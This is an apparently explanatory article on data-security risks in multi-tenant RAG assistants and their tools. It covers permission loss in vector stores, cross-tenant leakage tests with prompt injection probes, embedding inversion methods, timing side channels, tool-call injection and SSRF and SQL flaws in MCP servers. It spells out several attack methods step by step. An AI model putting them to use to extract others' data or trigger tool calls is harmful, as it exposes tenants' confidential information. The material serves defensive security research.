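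For some tasks, such as summarising the day's email, no text can be excluded. David C recommends that in these cases, while a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person, a rule that came out of an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the sales assistant could still summarise the hospital's email, but it couldn't look up the phone record in the same run, because the hospital has no access to the firm's customer database.

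## Search that ranks by relevance and ignores permission

A search can give someone a confidential document even if nobody has planted anything in the collection. Suppose the directors of the freezer firm have written a memo about closing its northern sales office. A salesman who works there asks the assistant what the firm has planned for the office next year, and the chunk nearest to his question comes from the memo. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a design for checking permissions during document search, calls this failure over-retrieval. The assistant fetches what is relevant to the question without limiting the results to what the person asking is allowed to see.

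### How documents lose their permissions

The directors probably meant to keep the memo private when they saved it. NVIDIA's red team commonly sees such protection fail in a RAG application for one of three reasons: the permissions were wrong in the original system, they were left out of the copy in the vector store, or they changed after the copy was made.

Wrong permissions can go unnoticed for years. A director may have opened a folder to the whole company to save time, and nobody outside the board ever came across it. An assistant that searches by meaning removes this accidental protection, because an employee can find a memo in that folder without knowing it exists. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant, shows employees only what they already have permission to see. Security experts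 told him that the problem is how much employees are allowed to see.

*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a Syskit study in which only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review before deploying them. Syskit sells software for managing Microsoft 365, so it benefits if the problem looks large. A permission check in the vector store cannot correct a permission that was set wrongly, since it would only enforce it.

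Copying documents into a vector store can remove permissions that were set correctly. The vendor's software has to read every document to fill the store, so it often holds a token with far more access than any one employee has. If it copies the memo's text without the list of people who may open it, the search can return the memo to anyone who uses it.

Microsoft's guide shows how much permission information can be lost when files are copied from SharePoint, its document-sharing product, into Azure AI Search, a search service that developers use for RAG. The indexer, the program that reads the documents, must use the application's own authority, not a particular user's. It needs permission to read all files, and full control of every site unless an administrator limits it to selected ones. For each file, it combines the permissions of the site, library, folder and file into a single access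 list, which the developer must attach to every chunk. The indexer doesn't support guest users or links that anyone in the organisation can open, and some of its processing features drop document permissions.

Whether such a gap exposes a document depends on the default. If a chunk lacks its access list, Azure AI Search cannot return it even to the right person, which is inconvenient but safe. But two preview versions from 2025 returned every document if an application presented the service's key without a user's token, according to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* (ACL stands for access control list and RBAC for role-based access control). Since November 2025, a request without a user's token has returned only public documents.

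The search index's copy of the permissions can also go out of date. Suppose the directors discover the open folder and restrict access to it. If the memo has its own permissions, Azure's indexer picks up a change to them on its next successful run. If the memo inherits its permissions from the folder, the indexer misses the change, and the search keeps using the old access list until someone requests a refresh. Restricting a folder is often the quickest way to protect many files at once, so this mistake is easy to make.

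Group membership can go stale in the same way. AWS's *Document-level access controls* explains that an application using Amazon's Bedrock service passes the user's email address, and Bedrock looks up the user's groups in data it collected earlier. An employee who left the finance group this morning may therefore still count as a member until the next collection.

One remedy is to search the source system directly instead of copying its documents. Microsoft recommends this for applications that need SharePoint's full permission model, so that SharePoint's current permissions apply. But Arceo and Narsing warn that a chunk retrieved in an earlier turn stays in the conversation history unless the application checks permissions again on each turn.

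### Why similarity cannot check permission

When several companies share one vector store, a search by one can also return another's documents. If another of the vendor's clients makes laboratory refrigerators and has a policy on hospital discounts, that policy might match the saleswoman's question better than her own firm's.

Arceo and Narsing write the rule for secure retrieval as

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

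Here D is the whole collection, d is a document or chunk in it, q is the question, and u is the user. The search returns d only if its relevance to the question exceeds the threshold θ and the policy P permits the user to read it.

Relevance depends only on the query q and the document d. If a director and the salesman type the same question about the northern office, the memo gets the same relevance score for both, so no threshold θ can give it to the director and withhold it from the salesman, however good the embedding model is.

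A developer could try to build permission into the text, for example by adding each firm's name to its chunks and to its employees' questions. This would bring a firm's questions closer to its own chunks on average, but a rival's chunk on exactly the right subject could still be nearest. A user could also type the rival's name. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, points out that an embedding contains no record of who may read it or when it expired, so that record has to come from somewhere else.

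According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), relational databases, which store data in linked tables, had developed their access controls over forty years. Vector databases were first released without these controls, and early releases of several had no login. The lack of controls is especially risky because someone who can read the stored embeddings can recover much of the original text.

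Another approach is to let the model read everything and filter its answer. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that removed passages copied from protected documents. It eliminated long word-for-word copies, but Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still revealed hidden facts by paraphrasing them. An attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the earlier answers, recovered 48% of those facts.

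Retrieval gating avoids this problem by applying the policy before any text enters the context. *Privacy Conductor* recommends applying it earlier still, to the identifiers of candidate documents, before the system fetches their content. A ranking computed over forbidden text can itself leak information. If the assistant told the salesman it had found a very relevant document but couldn't show it to him, he would learn that the directors had written about his office.

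*Privacy Conductor* counts both releasing a forbidden document and blocking a permitted one as errors. A test of gating has to measure both, because a search that returned nothing would never leak.

### A test with three tenants

Arceo and Narsing measured how often a shared search leaks without gating. They created three synthetic tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents of about 512 tokens on partly overlapping subjects. They ran 300 cross-tenant probes on each configuration of the system. In each probe, a user searched for another tenant's material, such as a finance user looking for engineering documents. A probe counted as a leak if the search returned any chunk the user had no right to see.

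Without gating, 98–100% of the probes leaked. With gating, none did.

Each probe behind the ungated figure asked for something that another tenant had, so it is unsurprising that the best matches belonged to that tenant. The figure is a good estimate of how easily a curious or malicious user could get another firm's data, but ordinary questions would probably leak data less often.

The 0% leakage rate comes from 300 probes, which on their own would rule out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. The better reason to trust the result is that a correct filter removes every forbidden chunk, whatever the question. The probes mainly confirm that the software applied the filter as its developers intended.

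Gating stopped the leaks whether the client (the user's side) or the server ran the loop of model passes and tool calls. But an attacker who controls the client can call a version of the search without the check, so Arceo and Narsing recommend running the loop on the server.

The check added about 19 milliseconds to each search: about 14 to contact the login server, about 5 to find the tenant's store, and less than 1 to evaluate the policy. Users would hardly notice the delay, since a commercial model took three to seven seconds to produce its output. Running the loop on the server added about three seconds per request, but that delay came from the extra round trip for tool calls.

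In a separate controlled test, Arceo and Narsing replaced the real embeddings with synthetic ones in which different tenants' documents had a similarity of about 0.95. This removed variation caused by the commercial embedding service, so the test measured only the search. Ungated search leaked on 52% of queries. This is compatible with the 98–100% in the main test, because that test sent questions aimed at other tenants' documents, while the controlled test used tenants' documents that were almost indistinguishable. Neither rate is an estimate of how often deployed applications leak.

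Gating also improved relevance in the controlled test. The share of relevant results in the top five rose from about 20% to 43%, and the top result was always relevant after gating. Gating removes other firms' chunks, and with them many of the near-matches that would otherwise compete with the right one.

Arceo and Narsing also sent 90 prompt injection probes to each configuration. These tried to override the system's instructions, impersonate a privileged role, exploit supposed debugging features or manipulate the context. Without gating, 72 of the 90 probes caused leaks when the client ran the loop, and 56 did when the server ran it. With gating, none did in either case, because the policy check relies on the user's token, which stays the same even if the user claims to be an administrator.

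The search returned other tenants' documents through ordinary relevance ranking, and plain probes leaked even more often than the injections did, so the ungated numbers don't measure how persuasive the injections were. The gated result covers only attacks by the person asking. Gating does not stop instructions planted in the hospital's email, which the saleswoman is allowed to read.

### Four designs for a shared system

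The rule leaves open how to store the tenants' chunks and when to apply the policy. A vendor has four main options.

| Design | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| A separate store for each tenant | Running and paying for 200 stores, including idle ones | The application connects to the wrong store |
| One store with a namespace for each tenant | No search across tenants | The application names the wrong namespace |
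| One shared space, filtered during the search | Possibly scanning every tenant's data for each question | A developer omits the filter, or a change in permissions takes time to reach the index |
| One shared space, filtered after the search | Fetching many results only to discard them | Few or none of the tenant's own chunks remain |

A namespace is a named partition inside a store. In Pinecone's hosted database, every search goes to a single namespace, so a developer who forgets a filter cannot accidentally search all two hundred firms' data. Separate namespaces can also cost much less, because Pinecone charges each query one read unit per gigabyte in the namespace, even when a filter narrows the results. If each firm had one gigabyte of data, a query would cost 1 read unit with separate namespaces and 200 in a shared namespace with a filter.

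Database suppliers disagree about how best to separate tenants. Pinecone recommends one namespace per tenant and stores each namespace separately in its serverless product, although its comparison of the options describes namespaces as only a logical separation. A vendor whose contracts promise physical separation would have to check which description applies. MongoDB recommends putting all tenants in one collection and telling them apart by a field in each record. Its advice assumes that the tenants can share one private network.

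Namespaces work less well inside a firm, where permissions overlap. The directors and the finance team may both need the memo, while finance and sales may both need the price list. Giving each group its own namespace would mean storing many documents several times and searching several namespaces for each question. A sensible design therefore gives each firm a namespace and filters the documents within it by permission. Pinecone advises developers to filter by group or role, because long lists of individual users slow the search and each filter condition accepts at most 10,000 values.

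Developers can also move the filter from the application into the database. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared the two approaches using 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. When they simulated mistakes in an application's filtering code, 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked. None leaked when the database did the filtering. The 0.2% depends on the mistakes they chose to simulate, so it isn't a rate to expect in practice. It is far below Arceo and Narsing's 98–100% because the application's filter usually worked.

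A developer could leave out a filter that runs inside the database unless the database adds it to every command automatically. PostgreSQL can do this through a feature called row-level security. Budigi and Sirigiri, who used PostgreSQL, argue that nobody can forget the filter when it runs inside the database, but their own example weakens this claim because the application has to supply the tenant's identifier in the command they print.

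### When a filter leaves nothing to read

Filtering after the search is easy to add because the search stays the same. The application fetches more results than it needs and discards those the user is not allowed to see. This works well in a small trial but can fail badly as the number of tenants grows.

Suppose the assistant needs five chunks and fetches 25 to be safe. The freezer firm owns 1% of the chunks that are equally relevant to the question, and other tenants own the rest. The expected number of the firm's own chunks among the 25 is

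25 × 0.01 = 0.25

The chance that none of the 25 chunks belongs to the firm is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. So in roughly four cases out of five, the assistant receives nothing from the saleswoman's own pricing policy, even though it is in the store. The application would have to fetch 500 chunks to expect five from the firm. But with three equal tenants, about eight of the 25 would remain, and a developer testing the system would see no problem.

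Arceo and Narsing measured this decline using sqlite-vec, a small search extension that cannot filter during the search. They fetched five times as many results as they needed. Recall@5 is the share of the correct results that appear among the five returned.

| Chunks in the store | Recall@5 | Time added by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.7 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.8 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.0 ms |
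| 50,000 | 0.002 | 3.0 ms |

Recall fell in exact proportion to the growth of the store, as expected if the number of fetched results stays fixed while other tenants' chunks multiply. In the freezer firm example, expected recall is 0.25 out of 5, or 0.05, which lies between the measured values for 1,000 and 10,000 chunks. Recall may be higher for real tenants, because a firm's documents use its own product names and so tend to match its employees' questions.

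Leakage stayed at 0% and the filter stayed fast throughout, so neither a security test nor a speed test would detect when the system was almost useless. Users would see vague answers, and the model might make up a plausible discount. A developer who traced the problem to the filter would be tempted to loosen it.

Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the permission filter during the search, such as pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus. They report a recall of 1.000 at every size with such databases. But a database on that list can still discard most of a tenant's results under its default settings.

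Large vector stores usually search with an approximate index, which is faster than comparing a question with every chunk because it examines only part of the collection. pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL, applies filters after scanning such an index. In an example from the pgvector documentation hosted by pgEdge, the scan returns the default 40 candidates, and a filter that matches 10% of rows leaves only about four. A tenant with 1% of the rows could expect an average of 0.4 results.

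Newer versions of pgvector can repeat the scan until they find enough permitted results or reach a limit, as pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* describes, but developers have to turn this feature on. Budigi and Sirigiri used an older version without it and measured speed and leakage, but not recall. With 20 equally sized tenants and 40 candidates, an approximate scan would leave about two permitted results for a query that asked for five, although PostgreSQL may have run their queries differently.

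OpenSearch's *Filtering vector search results* describes a method that filters during the search and returns the requested number of results whenever that many exist. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Milvus kept its recall steadier than standard indexes when few rows matched the filter, because it can switch to an exact comparison. It also reports that pgvector often chose an approximate scan when an exact one would have given perfect recall at a similar speed. For a small tenant in a large store, the simplest solution may be to compare the question with each of the tenant's few thousand chunks.

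One advantage of filtering after the search is that the filter can use the latest permissions. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a study of how to withdraw poisoned documents from a vector store, tested what happened just after an operator hid some items. When the filter ran inside the index of Milvus Lite, a small version of Milvus, 29–48% of probes still returned hidden items for a time, but none did when the filter ran after the search.

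A system can use both methods, filtering during the search to find enough of the tenant's chunks and then checking the results to catch recent changes. OGX, the open-source software in which Arceo and Narsing built their design, always runs the later check, even when the database has already filtered the results.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 studies of RAG defences and concluded that late permission checks are far riskier than early ones. They cite work by Namboothiri in which fetching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86% of queries. Arceo and Narsing's late filter leaked nothing, but they counted only chunks that the search returned, not ones it fetched and discarded, which may explain the difference. Discarded chunks still pass through the application's memory and could end up in a log or an error message.

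### Conditions for zero leakage

Arceo and Narsing's 0% holds only if the login service matches each token to the right tenant, every document is labeled with the correct owner when it enters the system, nobody changes that label afterwards, and the database applies filters correctly. They exclude attacks by anyone who has taken over the server process or runs the infrastructure. Gating also can't stop a model from repeating what it learned in training.

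The experiment didn't test the labels, because each synthetic document belonged to one tenant from the start and no one's permissions changed. The result is therefore good evidence about keeping firms apart when the labels are right, but weak evidence about cases like the northern office memo, whose permissions were wrong, missing or out of date. Liu and colleagues found that claims of zero leakage nearly always depend on assumptions like these. In one study they cite, a defence that relied on document labels remained vulnerable when 5–10% of the labels were wrong.

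The experiment also had no real login system, only a simple stand-in that matched tokens to tenants. In a deployed application, the user's identity may pass through several programs before it reaches the search. An application that uses Amazon's service, for example, has to pass the user's email address, and if it passes a colleague's by mistake, the search could apply the colleague's permissions.

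Databases sometimes fail to enforce boundaries. For example, Trail of Bits found a bug in Weaviate's client library that let a crafted question reach another collection.

The server's own code can also skip a check. In early 2026, Copilot Chat processed emails labelled confidential, although a policy should have stopped it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a "code issue" affected items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected, so an organisation that had tested the policy only on its inboxes would have found it working. Customers reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February.

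Arceo and Narsing also exclude side channels, which are indirect signals such as how long a search takes. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) demonstrated that these signals can reveal hidden data even when the database returns no forbidden row. In PostgreSQL, some commands search all rows and then check permissions on the matches. A command that matches a hidden row takes slightly longer because the database checks that row before discarding it.

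An attacker can use the delay to ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether any hidden price lies between 0 and 500,000. Each answer halves the range, so finding a whole number below a million takes about 20 questions, although the attacker may have to repeat each one to get a reliable timing. Espiritu and Cash combined such questions to reconstruct entire hidden rows. In the text-search systems Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, they instead used relevance scores, which depend on statistics from the whole collection, including documents the user can't see. They recovered indexed words and, in some cases, approximate text.

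These attacks need more freedom than the sales assistant gives its users, because someone typing questions into a chat window usually can't choose the database command or see exact scores. Espiritu and Cash also did not test searches over embeddings. The risk is greater where an application lets the model write its own database queries or returns relevance scores with the results. A vendor that gives each firm its own namespace or store faces less risk of one tenant spying on another, because a search never runs over the other firm's data.

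## Recovering text from stored embeddings

Permission checks control what a search returns, but someone who copies the vector store doesn't need to search it. Suppose a former contractor of the sales assistant's vendor keeps a backup that contains the embeddings of the freezer firm's documents but not their text. Although the backup contains only lists of numbers, it can often still expose the documents through embedding inversion, which means reconstructing a text from its embedding.

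*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) describes other ways to obtain embeddings, such as intercepting traffic between an AI agent and its database, or reading a misconfigured database. Many applications keep each chunk's text beside its embedding because the model needs the text to answer, so an intruder with access to the store can read the documents directly. Inversion matters when the text is stored elsewhere, as with the contractor's backup, or when a company sends only embeddings to a hosted database and keeps the documents itself.

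### Guessing, comparing and correcting

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treated inversion as a search for the text x whose embedding is closest to the stolen one:

x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x), e)

Here φ is the embedding model and e is the stolen embedding. Nobody could try every possible text, so the attack improves a guess in steps:

1. A model that has learned from many pairs of texts and embeddings guesses a text from e.
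2. The attacker embeds the guess with φ.
3. A second model reads the guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two, and writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop getting closer.

In one example, the hidden sentence gave the birth date and birthplace of Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist. The first guess had his name right but the date and town wrong, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second had the year right and "a German painter and glass artist" in place of "an artist". The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth matched the sentence exactly.

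Comparing embeddings at each round greatly improves recovery. In a test on 32-token texts, a model that received the embedding of each guess recovered 52% of the texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 4.2% for a model that revised its guesses without this feedback.

The attacker can produce the training pairs by sending public text to the embedding service. At 2023 prices, embedding five million passages of 70 tokens each cost $35. Morris and colleagues thought an attacker could realistically use the model that produced the stored embeddings, because so many developers rely on the same few. The attacker can then use the trained attack models against any store whose embeddings came from that service.

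### Recovery rates and text length

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the same method to newer commercial embeddings. The table combines their results for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small with those of Morris and colleagues for two older models.

| Embedding model | Type of text | Length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open model) | Wikipedia passages | 32 tokens | 92% |
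| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages | About 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages | About 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health-related requests | 60–80 characters | 47.4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General requests | 60–80 characters | 24.5% |

The lower rates for the newer model don't show that it is safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and followed one guess at a time, while the best results from 2023 came from 50 rounds with several candidate guesses kept at each. But they ignored capitalization, which makes a match slightly easier. The health requests often followed a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...", so the attack model may have guessed part of the wording without help from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure this by running a comparison without the embedding.

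Longer texts are much harder to recover. OpenAI's default chunk of 800 tokens is about ten times as long as the passages with an 8% recovery rate, and Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer than 128 tokens. An attacker is therefore unlikely to recover a full chunk of the pricing policy word for word this way. Short texts, such as the saleswoman's question or a one-line note from a phone call, are more exposed if the application stores their embeddings.

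A partial recovery can still reveal a secret. Morris and colleagues also tested hospital notes that were cut to 32 tokens and contained invented patient names. They recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but 89% of the full names. An attacker might need only the words "northern" and "close" to work out that the directors' memo is about closing the northern sales office.

### Fewer pairs, or none

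An attacker who cannot use the victim's embedding model may still get pairs from a leak. Chen and colleagues reduced the number needed to about a thousand. They first trained a text generator on embeddings from a model of their own, using public text. They then used the leaked pairs to calculate a matrix W that converts the victim's embeddings into theirs:

W = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀA

Each row of V is the victim's embedding of a leaked text, and the same row of A is the attacker's embedding of that text. Ordinary least squares, the method for fitting a line to data, gives the conversion between them, so the conversion needs no further training.

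With 1,000 pairs, the reconstructions scored between 38 and 46 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording appears in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 100. With a single pair, they scored about 10, compared with 7 when random numbers replaced the embeddings. Chen and colleagues call the single-pair attack partially successful, which seems to overstate the result.

The leaked pairs also need to resemble the target texts. When Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in *Zero2Text* with 1,000 pairs from a different kind of text, the score against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large fell from 41 to about 15.

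Their own attack needs no leaked pairs, but the attacker must be able to query the victim's embedding model. The attacker uses a language model to propose candidates for the next word of the hidden text, embeds some of them with the victim's model, and uses the results to update the conversion matrix as the attack proceeds. The attack scored about 25 against OpenAI's models, which means the reconstruction was rough.

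Keeping the embedding model's name secret may not prevent text recovery. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, sent unusual queries to a search system and compared the documents it returned with those that each candidate model would return. They ruled out any candidate that produced a different set. The method requires a copy of the searched documents, so it is a greater threat to an assistant built on public manuals than to one that searches the freezer firm's private files.

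In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extracted information from embeddings without matching text-embedding pairs or access to the victim's model. Different embedding models arrange texts in similar patterns, so they trained a translator to line up the patterns from two models. With the best combination of models, they extracted some information from 80% of 50 sampled company emails, as judged by GPT-4o. The extracted information was usually the gist of the email. For example, a message about an expense report awaiting approval became a garbled phrase about an "upcoming expense statement".

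The translator needs many embeddings from the unknown model. It worked almost as well with 50,000 as with a million, but poorly with 10,000. A store shared by 200 firms would reach 50,000 with 250 chunks from each, so sharing makes this attack easier for someone who steals the whole store.

### Adding noise

A simple defence is to add a little random noise to each number in an embedding. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered search quality by only 2% but cut the attack's score for matching phrases to 13% of its former value.

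Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, explain why the attack suffers so much. If the attacker can only use the noisy service, both the stolen embedding and the embedding of each guess contain noise. The difference between them then has twice the variance. For an embedding of 768 numbers, the typical size of this error is

√2 × 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.39

which is large beside an embedding whose own length is normally 1. As the guess gets closer to the hidden text, the noise hides the remaining difference.

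Wang and colleagues then used only noisy embeddings to train a model that removes most of the noise before inversion. This improved the phrase-matching score by about 154% over the older attack, so tests against the older attack overstate how well noise protects a store. The recovered text may still not be fully readable, because the older attack did so badly on noisy embeddings. Noise also failed to stop the attacks by Chen and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues.

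### Secret rotations and added coordinates

Some newer designs change the embeddings so that the search itself keeps groups of documents apart. Each group has a policy, a rule about who may read it. In the sales assistant, each client firm could have its own. *Trans-RAG* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each organisation a secret transformation and reports that the resulting sets of embeddings are almost perpendicular, at an angle of 89.90°.

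Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, analyse several such designs together. In simplified form, a trusted server replaces the embedding e of a document under policy p with

v = [Rₚe ; M aₚ]

and scales the result to length 1. Rₚ is a rotation, aₚ is a short list of extra coordinates that marks the policy, and M sets how much these coordinates count. The server transforms each question in the same way, and the storage provider sees only the transformed versions. Search within a policy still works because rotating two embeddings together leaves the angle between them unchanged.

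With a large enough M, every document under the user's policy outranks every other document. Assume that all embeddings and markers have length 1 and that the markers of different policies are perpendicular. For a question q and a document d under the same policy, the similarity is

(q · d + M²) / (1 + M²)

For a document under another policy p′, the markers contribute nothing, and the similarity is

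(Rₚq · Rₚ′d) / (1 + M²)

The product of two embeddings of length 1 lies between −1 and 1. So the numerator is at least M² − 1 for a document under the same policy and at most 1 for any other. The worst match under the right policy beats the best match under the wrong one if

M² − 1 > 1, or M² > 2

With M² = 3, for example, the saleswoman's own documents would all score at least 0.5 and other firms' documents at most 0.25. The application would still need a cut-off between those values, because otherwise a search for ten results in a firm with only six chunks would also return four chunks from other firms.

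A very large M can also make search inaccurate, because it shrinks differences in relevance by a factor of 1 + M². One published implementation sets M to a billion, a value intended for a different measure of distance. When Nouyep and colleagues used that value with cosine similarity, the computer could no longer distinguish the scores, and the search found only 2% of the correct results. No other policy's documents leaked, so a test of isolation alone would have missed the failure.

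### An attacker who works with the storage provider

Nouyep and colleagues tested isolation on 3,600 medical documents under nine policies. Every query returned at least one forbidden document when the embeddings were unprotected, and no query did with any of the transformations.

They then tested a much stronger attacker, a user with access under one policy who colludes with the storage provider to attack another policy. Colluding gives the user pairs of original embeddings and their transformed versions under the target policy, which neither party would normally have alone. The user fits a matrix to these pairs by least squares, much as Chen and colleagues did, and can invert it to recover other original embeddings or apply it to forge a query.

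| Method | Normal top-ten results kept | Pairs needed to recover embeddings | Pairs needed to forge queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG | 91–95% | 300–400 | 500–1,800 |
| One shared rotation with added coordinates | 100% | 200–300 | 200–300 |
| Distance-comparison-preserving encryption | 96–97% | 300–400 | 500–1,200 |

An attack counted as successful if its top ten search results overlapped by at least 80% with the correct ones. "Recovered" embeddings are therefore ones that behave like the originals in a search, and the attacker would still have to invert them to get text.

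A few hundred pairs are enough even for embeddings of 1,024 numbers, because real embeddings vary mostly along fewer directions. Forging a query takes more pairs when each policy has its own secret rotation, and the number grows with the length of the embedding. If all policies share one rotation, users can learn it from their own policy's pairs and need only one pair from the target policy to find its marker. In either case, a forger must also be able to query the store without going through the trusted server. Nouyep and colleagues suggest blocking this by having the server authenticate every query, and periodically changing the secret transformations so that old pairs no longer help a forger.

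Even without help, the storage provider can learn which documents share a policy. Nouyep and colleagues identified these groups almost perfectly by clustering the transformed embeddings. The provider could therefore see that the directors' private collection had suddenly grown, though not what the new documents were about.

These methods are therefore a reasonable protection against accidentally mixing tenants' search results, but a weak choice for a vendor that doesn't trust its storage provider, especially if the provider might also have a customer account.

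### What encryption adds

Ordinary file encryption would make the contractor's backup unreadable without the key. But a standard vector database has to decrypt embeddings to compare them, so file encryption doesn't protect them from an intruder who can query the running database or read its memory.

Distance-comparison-preserving encryption scrambles embeddings but roughly preserves which of two documents is closer to a question, so the database can search without decrypting them. Searches still return 96–97% of the normal top ten results. However, the preserved distances also let an attacker learn the scrambling from aligned pairs, and the storage provider can still group documents by policy.

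Other cryptographic methods aim to hide more from the database, but need extra mechanisms to search encrypted embeddings. Nouyep and colleagues suggest considering them when confidentiality matters most. With any of these methods, the vendor has to protect the keys, and an intruder on the server that holds them could search as any tenant.

Encryption also doesn't settle how long to keep embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and retention rules for embeddings that suit the original text. If the directors delete their memo, the vendor should delete its embeddings too, including the copies in backups.

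## Tool calls that pass model output to privileged code

A tool call makes other software act, often on databases, files or networks that the user could not reach directly, whereas searching a vector store only adds text to the model's context.

When the saleswoman's question leads the model to call "find_contacts", the orchestration layer, the code that connects the model to its tools, finds the call in the model's output. It checks that the argument, the hospital's name, has the declared type, a string, and passes it to the function, which builds a database query from it and runs the query with whatever access the server has. None of these steps checks where the string came from, and the model may have taken it from a customer's email in the same context rather than from her question.

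*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who knows an application's tool-call format can trigger a call by asking the model to repeat text in that format. The model only copies the text, but the orchestration layer runs it as a real call with the attacker's arguments. The attack worked in all six orchestration frameworks tested. The paper concludes that a tool must treat every argument from a model as untrusted.

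Models alter many hostile arguments before sending them to a tool. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that attacks a tool through a working agent and revises its prompt after each failure. In one test, the model kept neutralising the punctuation that would have turned a file path into a command, and the attack took eight rounds. In another, the model replaced a manipulated project number with an ordinary one. These changes can make a faulty tool look safe in routine testing, but an attacker who can keep trying may still get through.

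Ananto and colleagues avoided this problem by sending hostile arguments directly to the tools of 273 MCP servers. They confirmed 253 bugs in 118 of the servers (43%). In 64 cases a tool could reach files outside its permitted folder, and in three an argument could run operating-system commands. Most of the other bugs were probably less serious: in 115 cases the tool returned hostile text unchanged, and in 58 an attacker could insert text into logs. Many of the tools relied on the model to clean their inputs.

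### Code that the model writes

Running a model's output through "exec" or "eval" is one of the most serious faults that NVIDIA's red team keeps finding. These functions run any text as program code. Suppose a saleswoman asks for a chart of freezer sales by month. The model writes a few lines of code, and "exec" runs them in the same process that holds the database password. A sentence in a customer's email could lead the model to add a line that reads the password. Filters around "exec" are weak protection, because NVIDIA found that attackers can hide a command under several layers of obfuscation.

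Developers can also run model-written commands without intending to. Bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a computer, has a tool for saving files. The tool's code inserted the file's path into a system command that ran with full administrator rights. Sun and colleagues showed that a crafted path could run any command inside bytebot's container, the isolated environment that holds its tools. The tool's description did not indicate that this was possible.

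Some tools run code by design, which makes it hard to decide whether to count them as vulnerabilities. When Ananto and colleagues tried VIPER-MCP on their 273 servers, it confirmed 11 exploits. Four were in servers where their own method had found nothing, and all four involved tools meant to run code or commands, such as a Python interpreter. Ananto and colleagues don't count these as bugs because the tools worked as documented. But such a tool can do as much harm as a faulty one if an outsider's text reaches it. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of MCP servers on the public internet, counted 687 tools that could run system commands without access controls.

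### Queries that the model writes

A parameterised query protects "find_contacts" well, because the developer writes the command and the model supplies only the hospital's name. It doesn't protect a tool that accepts a whole query from the model, because the developer hasn't fixed the command in advance. Databases generally don't accept a parameter in place of a table or database name.

The internet-security company Akamai examined about 300 official MCP servers and published flaws in three, all for database products. That would be a low rate, but Akamai considers the flaws representative of a broader problem.

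The server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large datasets, had the most elaborate protection. It verified each user's identity, assigned a clearance level and checked every query. But it did not check the database name, one of the query function's five arguments. The server put this name in front of the query, so an attacker could use it to insert entire commands. The checker examined only the first part of the combined text. Apache issued a patch about a month after Akamai reported the flaw.

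The server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, accepted any query that began with SELECT, the SQL command for reading data. Such a query can read any table, including ones the user should not see. The server also required no login when developers made it available over a network. Akamai reports a severity score of 10.0 for the Pinot flaws, the maximum on the industry's standard scale. StarTree, which develops the server, added a login option two weeks after hearing from Akamai, but the weak query check remained.

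Alibaba's server required no login and had a tool that searched descriptions of database tables, so an attacker could request those descriptions without injecting anything. Alibaba decided not to fix this.

### Addresses that the server fetches

Suppose the sales assistant also has a tool for reading web pages, so that the saleswoman can ask about a tender on the hospital's website. The model supplies the address, and the vendor's server sends the request from inside the vendor's network. The server can therefore open the vendor's internal administration page, which outsiders cannot reach directly. An outsider who gets the model to supply that page's address can reach it through the server, an attack called server-side request forgery.

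On a cloud machine, the most valuable target is often the metadata service, an internal address where the machine can get temporary credentials for its cloud account. If the tool fetches those credentials and returns them, they enter the model's context.

### Five organisations with the same flaw

In May 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argued that request forgery in MCP servers had a structural cause. He predicted that, if so, teams that shared no code or owner would all produce it. By October, five organisations had fixed the flaw after he reported it to them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*). Their servers took all or part of an address from outside and sent a request without checking its actual destination.

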